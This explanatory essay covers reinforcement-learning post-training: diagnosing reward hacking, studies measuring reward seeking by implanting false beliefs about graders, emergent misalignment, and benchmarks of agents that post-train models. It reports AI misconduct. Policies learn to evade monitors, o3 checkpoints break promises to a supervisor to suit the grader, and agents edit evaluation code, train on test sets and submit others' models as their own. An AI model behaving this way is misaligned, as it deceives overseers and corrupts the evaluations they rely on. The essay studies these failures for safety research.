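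Rolling back doesn't repair the reward, so the policy will probably learn the same shortcut again if training resumes unchanged. Repairing the reward without rolling back can also fail, because the policy may keep using the shortcut, as it did when Lu and colleagues began their repairs late. The developer should do both and check that the chosen checkpoint predates the shortcut's rise, since the reference score can keep improving for a while after a shortcut starts to spread.

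### From symptom to first action

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the first action should usually be a quick test or a pause that the developer can undo:

| Symptom | Likely cause | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while the reference score falls over several checks | The policy is exploiting the judge | Pause, read the top-scoring answers, and roll back to before the shortcut spread |
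| A phrase or layout spreads through the top-scoring answers | The judge or rubric favours it | Delete it from a sample and rescore; if the scores drop, correct the judge or rubric |
| Most answers approach the token limit | The rubric rewards added content but rarely penalises errors or padding | Compare answers with early ones without using the rubric, then add the missing criteria |
| The gradient norm jumps | A new exploit, fast learning or unstable training | Run the reference judge immediately |
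| The monitor flags fewer rollouts, but a second detector finds as many hacks | The policy has learned to avoid the monitor | Remove the penalty, roll back, and try GRAFT or a stronger monitor |
| Nearly all answers become wrong after the developer adds a penalty | The penalty outweighs the main reward | Roll back, lower the penalty and add easier problems |
| Errors or default scores become more common | A fault in the reward code, which the policy may be triggering | Stop, fix the code and roll back to before the increase |
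| Reward stays flat, but readers find correct answers that earned nothing | The checker rejects valid forms | Label a sample of rejected answers and fix the checker |
| Most groups have identical rewards | The prompts are too easy or too hard, or the criteria are too coarse | Change the mix of prompts or refine the criteria |
| Both judges' scores rise, but readers see no improvement | The judges share a weakness, or the rubric omits something important | Have people compare old and new answers without knowing which is which |

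## What the trained model learns about its grader

Closing a loophole or rolling back to an earlier checkpoint deals with one shortcut at a time, but the policy may have learned something broader. For example, a policy that has earned reward by marking difficult tests as skipped may have learned only that trick, which stops earning reward once the developer fixes the test runner. Or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and then do that, a tendency called *reward seeking*. This tendency persists after the fix and can carry over to graders that were not used in training.

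### Reward seeking without hacking, and hacking without reward seeking

A policy can have either habit without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Does not think about the grader | Works out what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaves as intended** | Simply solves the coding task | Considers faking the test results, expects a grader to catch it, and solves the task |
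| **Hacks the reward** | A game-playing program steers a boat in circles because that scores points | Concludes that faking the results will score higher, and does it |

In the top-right case, the policy does the work properly because it expects a check, and it might act differently where it expects none. This case is the hardest to notice because an answer key and a reference judge would both give the work full marks.

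*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a training run of OpenAI's o3, chosen because it is so clear. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. On tests built to bring out such behaviour, two checkpoints from the run reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to suit it in 39–42%. Some of those actions must therefore have occurred without written reasoning about the grader, so reading the reasoning is not enough to measure the behaviour.

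Counting a model's hacks does not show whether it is seeking reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models used exploits held out of their training more often than before, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Either reward seeking or a general readiness to cheat on tests would produce that result.

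### Why varied training may favour reward seeking

Suppose a model is trained on 100,000 rollouts. If one grader scores them all, a trick that fools it can earn reward 100,000 times. If 100 graders with different flaws each score an equal share, a trick that fools only one of them can earn reward 1,000 times. But a habit of working out what the current grader checks for can still earn reward in all 100,000 rollouts.

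This is an argument about selection. In Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it reinforced, and the pattern's likelihood beforehand also matters. The replicator equation from evolutionary biology is a simple way to put numbers on this:

change in *q* ∝ *q*(1 − *q*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

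Here *q* is the share of rollouts with the pattern, *r*₁ is their average reward, and *r*₀ is the average reward of the others. If reward-seeking rollouts average 0.2 more reward, the right-hand side is 0.002 when they make up 1% of rollouts and 0.05 when they make up half. The pattern spreads about 25 times faster at half than at 1%, so it could look negligible for much of a run and then take over quickly.

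The essay *Physics of RL* extends this kind of equation to many training environments. In its toy model, each rollout either reasons about reward or doesn't. Each kind of rollout has its own skill level, which improves with practice, and what the policy learns in one environment partly transfers to similar ones. In the simulations, reward seeking dominates once the number of environments passes a threshold. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the higher the threshold, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

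The result requires reward seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer between environments at least as well as ordinary skill does. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the policy do the same task while thinking about reward, which the essay calls unrealistic. One reader objected that reward seeking may be parasitic on ordinary skill, in which case training puts little pressure on the policy to learn both. Another point from the discussion is that arithmetic also works across many environments, so varied training should favour many useful abilities in the same way.

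Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that splits the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it and measures each one. Researchers can use it to test arguments like the one above on real runs, and the team checked it on several models and training pipelines. Such measurements could show whether varied training pushes policies towards reward seeking, as the toy model suggests. How far a policy moves will also depend on how often it reasons about its grader at the start, since training cannot reinforce behaviour that never appears in a rollout.

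### Giving a model a false belief about its grader

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks reward and a model that follows the developer's intentions give the same answers. To tell them apart, Højmark's team at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

Using the prompt to tell a model something false about what its grader rewards works badly, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the false claim as fact. The documents covered what the grader rewards but not how models respond, so that the models would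 have no behaviour to imitate.

A single belief still leaves the result ambiguous. Suppose the documents claim that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the model starts to write them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In early trials, models did draw conclusions of this sort. The final method therefore gives a second party the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse:

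grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when the other party wants them

If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, an invented EU law. Two more style choices, about quotation marks and error handling, made the result less dependent on one coding habit.

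Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints of an o3 run that trained for capabilities without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the average gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew in the grader's favour. The gap changed comparatively little in pairs without the grader. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, it should have changed more in those pairs too. The rise was clear on short Python exercises, but results were mixed on tasks that involved an ethical dilemma and on longer agentic exercises.

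Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so they repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other said the reverse. This is how often the model broke its promise:

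| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly as often before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it dishonest. It did become honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents claimed that the leadership wanted the task done. In both columns, the late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewards. In a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

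These figures come from a single run, and the checkpoints are not OpenAI's released o3, which also had safety training. Fine-tuning on documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

### Checking the method on known cases

To check the method against known answers, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, and training had moved this copy towards users, but not quite enough to reverse that preference. Changes between related models are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

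Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to hack coding tasks by editing the test files. Both had larger grader gaps than the original models. For comprehensions, the gap averaged over the three other parties rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than how to edit them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, notes that the smaller change in Kimi matches Redwood's impression of how strongly each model had learned to hack. Another possible reason is that the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean less to a model from another company.

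### The failed replication on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 for a course project and not finding the effect. Olmo 3 is a natural choice because it is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Olmo may not have become a reward seeker. OpenAI's run was probably much longer and included more kinds of task, and if the toy model is roughly right, a run below the threshold produces no reward seeking. Olmo also went through preference tuning before reinforcement learning. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that preference tuning sharply reduced how often the model says it may be under evaluation. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate again, and about three extra weeks of it roughly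 doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter version. But mentioning tests more often is very different from obeying a grader against the user's wishes.

The other possibility is that the model did not adopt the false beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is therefore ambiguous. Their models sometimes answered direct questions about the implanted facts correctly but then failed to use those facts in a task. A positive control would help separate the two explanations. If the same documents reveal a large gap in a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader, the null result on the ordinary model becomes much stronger evidence. For now, the null result is a reason to doubt that every run with verifiable rewards produces reward seekers, but it provides little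 evidence about o3.

### How strong a motive the evidence supports

Some worries about reward seeking concern a model that wants reward for its own sake and would seize control of the reward process if it could. The o3 results don't show that o3 is such a model. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would tamper with its own reward signal, and thinks that in certain kinds of coding context it wants to solve the task. But the commenter still expects reinforcement learning to push sufficiently capable models at least partly towards wanting reward or something similar. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward is only one of several similar motives that training could favour, and that their risks differ.

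Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval in itself and one that wants approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. They also treat reward seeking as a matter of degree and context, so a policy may follow its grader in coding tasks and ignore it in conversation.

Other companies' models show signs of something similar. According to the Anthropic reports that the team cites, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests the representation was helping the model earn reward. Neither result measures whether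 the model would side with the grader against its developers.

### When hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

Rewarding hacks can also cause misbehaviour that has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of this line of work, models trained on overt reward hacking came to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task, and misbehaved more often on prompts unlike those in training. Rewarding a model for exploiting a gap in a test suite could therefore lead to harm well outside programming.

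*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that the effect also occurs outside a frontier company, but less consistently. This follow-up used open models that learned about the hacks either from their prompts or from synthetic documents. The prompted models gave the more extreme examples of misbehaviour, while some of those trained on documents misbehaved more often overall. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. That doesn't contradict the replication's null result on Olmo 3, because the replication examined ordinary training, while the follow-up set out to produce hacking.

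*Inoculation prompting* is a partial remedy. During training, the prompt tells the model that the shortcut is allowed, for example that it may special-case the tests in this exercise. The developer removes that sentence at deployment. The model still learns the hack, since the grader's flaw remains, but because the instructions permitted it, training is less likely to teach the model to defy instructions.

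Inoculation can also hide misalignment. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes models that seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests after interventions of this kind, but the bad behaviour often came back when prompts resembled the context in which they had learned it. In a related experiment, a model trained on a mixture of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. Developers who use inoculation should therefore run safety tests in coding environments like those used in training, as well as in ordinary chat.

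### Designing graders with this in mind

A more accurate grader removes rewards for hacking, but it does not remove reward seeking, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards also earns full reward. Similarly, if the policy already acts on its beliefs about the grader, a penalty may teach it only that this grader now punishes the behaviour.

The designer can still avoid rewarding the habit more than necessary. The policy should not have access to grading scripts, score fields or stray metadata. Both o3 checkpoints the team examined searched for or read the grader, in up to a third of samples on the tests designed to elicit reward seeking. The task description and the reward should also agree. When they conflict, as with the odd number, the policy gets more reward by following the grader than by following the user, and every such prompt reinforces that choice. If the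 designer can't repair the reward, changing the instruction to permit the rewarded behavior at least removes the conflict.

Switching judges or dropping criteria at random reduces the reward for narrow tricks, but by the selection argument it could increase the reward for guessing at the grader. None of these experiments measured that trade-off. A single flawed grader is known to cause damage, so it would be premature to avoid varying the graders for this reason alone. It makes more sense to compare early and late checkpoints using the same contrasting documents. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the grader gap could warn a developer that the reward has started to favour something unintended, though nobody has yet shown that this works during a live run.

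## When agents build the whole pipeline, and how that differs from autonomous research

A single agent can now do nearly all the jobs in a training run. That alone doesn't make it a researcher, because people may have made the important decisions before it started.

### Five questions

Five questions help to tell a component from a researcher:

1. Who chooses the goal?
2. Who writes the measure of success?
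3. Who may change that measure?
4. Who decides what to try next?
5. Who accepts the result?

| System | Goal | Measure of success | May change the measure | Decides what to try next | Accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge inside GRPO | Developer | Developer, sometimes with a model-written rubric | Developer | The training algorithm | Developer |
| Reward-design search | Developer | Whoever defined the task | Nobody during the search | A language model, inside a fixed loop | The task's own measure |
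| Agent that post-trains a model for a given benchmark | Benchmark's designers | Benchmark's designers | Nobody, under the rules | The agent | A held-out test and a check for cheating |
| Automated researcher on a set problem | People | People | People | The agent | A separate evaluator, then people |
| System that picks its own questions | The system | The system | The system | The system | The system, unless outsiders check |

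A judge inside GRPO makes none of these decisions, even though its mistakes can ruin the run. A reward-design search gives a model more freedom. In Eureka, GPT-4 could rewrite the reward code freely but could not change the fitness measure that ranked the results. This restriction matters because an agent that can edit its own test can pass it without doing the work.

The essay *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides research judgement into strategic taste (choosing a problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). An agent with a set benchmark needs only tactical taste, while a system that picks its own questions needs both, as well as someone outside it to check the answers. If one system writes the measure and accepts the result, a misunderstanding in the measure can go undetected, as it could in LEARN-Opt.

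The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, proposes an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. It comes fairly close to the last row, though people gave it a field and some starting code. Most of the careful measurement has been done on agents whose goal and test were set by people.

### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The agents got no starter code or training data. They could use any method but were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model. A language-model judge then read their code, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

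In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, where the untrained model scored zero on a first sample. The agent wrote a filter to keep test problems out of its data, then started training on about 203,000 examples. That job timed out 38% of the way through, after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file, and the model then scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

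Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average in the March 2026 paper, 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official post-trained versions of the same models. Each benchmark's weight in that average is proportional to

1 ÷ (official model's score − untrained model's score)

so a point counts for more where official post-training gained less. The weights below follow from this formula, and all scores are percentages averaged over the four models:

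| Benchmark | Weight | Untrained, standard prompt | Untrained, shown examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 22% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench, easy subset | 18% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 9% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
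| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 9% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **7.5** | **18.1** | **23.2** | **51.1** |

Much of the rise from 7.5% comes from answering in the right format. Pretrained models have often learned an answer but don't give it in the form the test expects, and a few examples in the prompt raise their score to 18.1% without further training. Opus 4.6's lead over that baseline comes entirely from function calling. On the other six benchmarks combined, the models it trained scored slightly below the baseline. A quarter of Opus 4.6's total gain came from raising the GPQA score to 25.5%, which is about what guessing among four options would earn.

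Function calling, where a model turns a request into a correctly written call to a program, is also where agents beat professional teams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Another agent-trained model, based on SmolLM3-3B, reached 91% against the official 84%. These are best cases, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on BFCL across all its runs, partly because the judge caught it training on test data for three of the four base models. The part of the public data set labelled "train" holds the evaluation questions. The 89% run counted because the judge did not flag it, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge their judge can miss cases.

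Extra time helped up to a point. Agents averaged 10–12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth hour.

Scores have risen since. The ICML version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, with the official models still at 51.1%. In the March paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6, released about six months later, scored 23.2%.

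### How agents broke the rules

The rules barred agents from changing the evaluation, but in early trials a Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its score. A Claude agent downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it had. Rank and colleagues then tightened the prompts and added the judge.

The judge's later audit raised 23 flags across five agents. The crudest cases loaded the test set as training data. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the GPQA questions ten times, with a code comment stating that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its own data and, in one case, added a suffix to the function names while leaving the logic and tests unchanged. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training examples to target those failures. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own.

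One violation looks more like forgetting. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI key that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. Two and a half hours in, it wrote that it must not use the key to generate data. Around hour seven, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had dropped out of its context by then. If so, a rule in the prompt is weaker protection than a key that works only for evaluation.

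Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, and Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking. The evidence for that link is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. The problem persists in newer models. Lim, Huang and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 as the agent for the experiments described below because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either varied widely between runs or contaminated their training data.

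### Copying a stronger model, or fitting one test

A common criticism is that these agents mostly *distil* stronger models, training the small model on text that a better one wrote. Every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. In the HumanEval run, Opus 4.5 searched for OSS-Instruct, a public collection whose solutions came from an OpenAI model. Distillation is a legitimate method that companies use for their own small models. But it needs a better model to copy, so success with it is weak evidence that agents could improve the strongest models.

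It also means the agents rarely faced the problems of reward design. Only Claude agents used GRPO, always after fine-tuning and with a simple check for the correct answer. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

The other criticism is that an agent given one target will optimize for it and neglect everything else. *Athanor* (2026) describes PostTrainBench as producing one specialist model per benchmark. The 89% model only had to call functions, and its score would not have dropped if it had lost every other skill. Google's Gemma also has to chat, write and refuse harmful requests. RSI Arena, a competition that *Athanor* mentions, uses a broader test. Ten agents each post-train the same 30-billion-parameter model, and the results are ranked by people's preferences.

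### Changing strategy when a strategy fails

Agents that are free to decide what to try next don't necessarily use that freedom. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They defined a *strategy* as the choice of training algorithm, data source and stages, and counted everything else, such as learning rates, formatting and bug fixes, as *execution*. Agents changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts.

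The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code started with fine-tuning of all the model's weights in 71.9% of its runs. Codex CLI started with a cheaper method that trains only a small number of weights in 89.5%. Lim and colleagues split the resulting shortfall in two:

total gap = [V\* − V\*(*s*₁)] + [V\*(*s*₁) − V]

Here V is the agent's best score, V\*(*s*₁) is the best score its first strategy could reach with perfect execution, and V\* is the best score any strategy could reach. If those are 65, 70 and 80, the agent loses 5 points to imperfect execution and another 10, which tuning can't recover, to its choice of strategy.

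They then tried to find out what was missing, using Opus 4.6 and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training recipes and a second agent that diagnosed each checkpoint. With these additions, the agent closed an average of 75.1% of the gap to the official model across three benchmarks, up from 48.6%. But it adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, it recorded that fine-tuning had stopped helping and wrote a script for reinforcement learning, but never ran it.

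Human advice at the start changed the agent's strategy but not its tendency to stick with a plan that had stopped working. On AIME, a reviewer asked for reinforcement learning. The agent carried it out competently and even dropped an unnecessary warm-up stage, but it kept to the new plan after progress stopped. A single instruction partway through worked better. Lim and colleagues took one saved run per benchmark, restarted it from a midpoint and told the agent to switch to a named alternative. The redirected run beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it reaffirmed its plan every time.

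The 17-point figure probably overstates what a supervisor could add in a live run, because Lim and colleagues chose the midpoint and the alternative from runs that had already finished. Sticking with one strategy can also be sensible when an agent has only ten hours. It is harder to defend on AIME, where scores stayed near zero and even the most flexible agent changed strategy in only 10.6% of its transitions.

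Working in a team doesn't automatically help. The agents in *Athanor* all converged on one body of training data. The paper's related-work discussion compares this to an "idea basin", a small region of ideas that an agent keeps returning to. Training may help more. The RSI-Dojo system collects and filters records of past experiments, then fine-tunes agents on them, and *RSI-Prime* (2026) adds more detailed supervision for long experiments. Lim and colleagues suggest making "continue or switch" an explicit choice after each evaluation and training agents on pairs of runs that differ only in that choice.

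### Making agents engineer reinforcement learning

PostTrainBench can't show whether agents can build a reinforcement learning pipeline, because they can do well on it without one. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets six tasks at three levels. At the lowest level, the agent trains a model on fixed data with a rule-based reward. At the highest, the model has to act in an environment during training, and the agent must build the system that collects those rollouts and learns from them. Each agent works in an isolated workspace and submits its models to a grading service, which logs every submission and code change.

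The best result was on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, where a policy might have to find a mug, wash it and put it on a shelf. One agent raised the score there from 5.97 to 93.28 by fine-tuning the policy on examples and then running GRPO on fresh rollouts. On DeepSearchQA, which tests answering questions by searching, the gain was 2.75 points, within the noise of the evaluation. Changing only the language model behind the agent moved the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

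ALFWorld was also the only task where reinforcement learning during interaction gave the best final model. On every other task, supervised pipelines did best within the budget. The benchmark therefore contains one clear demonstration of the skill it was built to test, on a task where success is easy to check automatically. The supervised results also make the agents' preference for fine-tuning in PostTrainBench look more reasonable, at least for short runs.

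Larger tests are coming. OpenRSI, a project led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and a research group at Amazon, has published a preview of an index that turns well-known open projects into tasks for agents. Fixed programs score the results, and the baseline is the human team's recipe. In the sample post-training task, the agent creates reinforcement learning tasks in five domains for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each run is allowed 20,864 H100-hours, about 2,000 times PostTrainBench's budget. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for an H100, one run would cost between $52,000 and $63,000, so few groups will be able to repeat runs often enough to measure their variation.

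The "RSI" in OpenRSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. OpenRSI's tasks belong in the same row of the table as PostTrainBench, regardless of budget, because OpenRSI has fixed programs and human baselines.

### Automated researchers on set problems

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have more freedom to invent methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks and reward hacking.

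For each fault, one group of agents surveyed the literature and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranked a few ideas, and described its favourite in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, computing for each the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

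closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark. Fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43, and a method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero.

This set-up addresses several objections to PostTrainBench. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that distilled a stronger model or used evaluation data. The evaluator disqualified models that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing one further benchmark. The top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They helped in almost every setting of Petri, an audit in which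 another model probes for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

The variety of benchmarks was essential because improvements did not generalise when the agents optimised a single one, much as a policy can over-optimise a single judge. A developer who wants an agent to fix a fault therefore has to supply several independent measures of it, and developing those takes substantial research.

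For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved every benchmark, which may be due as much to the lack of a second try as to the ideas themselves.

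The cost comparison is less open to that objection. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the cost of processors, which is less than the $1,200 one researcher earned for eight hours.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. Lim and colleagues found that one human instruction could add 17 points, but the advice came at different times in the two studies. In both, a direction given at the start didn't help much once the agent had begun to repeat itself. The alignment agents also opened a fresh session for every attempt and ranked several ideas before choosing one, so they had to reconsider their approach dozens of times. Lim and colleagues'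 agent worked in one long context and was never forced to reconsider.

People still chose the faults, the benchmarks and the criteria for success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a similar division of labour, in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

### Judging research without a score

An agent that picks its own questions has to judge ideas before any benchmark can grade them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgement with pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time.

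With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 right answers, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so the model may be doing little better than guessing. The estimate for researchers is well outside that interval.

A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might change both numbers. The labels also record which proposal experts preferred, so a model with good but unusual taste would score badly. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have taught more.

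The automated researchers didn't need good judgement about ideas, because each idea took half an hour to test and an evaluator scored the result. They could try 150 and keep one. That approach isn't practical for research programmes that take a year to show results, and Baig and colleagues count evaluating ideas for such programmes among the hard-to-verify tasks that make safety research difficult to automate. Using a model like this as the judge in GRPO to train another model to propose research would bring back all the problems of a weak judge.

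### How close the parts are to the whole

Opinions differ on how soon agents will run all of post-training and how much that would speed up AI development. Rank and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that full automation of post-training was still out of reach, but that the gap to the official models might close faster than expected.

AI can do a large share of the work on its successor without making progress accelerate. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time a project needs, and AI makes it five times faster. Experiments, computing power and decisions about what to build account for the other 60%. The project then takes 68% as long as before, so it runs about 1.5 times as fast, and further improvements in coding can save at most another 8% of the original time.

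Lambert expects this friction to persist. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models will become central to their own development and that large social changes are coming, but he predicts progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that applying more agents and computing power to a problem brings more repetition and loss. The 2.1% rate of strategy changes and the agents' convergence on one data set are consistent with this.

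Jack Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, responded to PostTrainBench by predicting that within two years a model will be able to take an objective, find an open-weight model and improve it for that purpose without help. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in the matter, but the forecast is a modest step beyond what agents did on BFCL. OpenAI has also begun to describe its work in terms of recursive self-improvement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 11 November that the company had published two pieces discussing the idea on the same day, one of them detailing how its researchers use coding agents.

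Anthropic already limits Claude's help with frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. In a passage that Willison quotes from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company says it does this because recent models can accelerate their own development. Even an agent that only carries out other people's plans, without choosing its own research questions, could speed up the work of a competitor or a careless developer.
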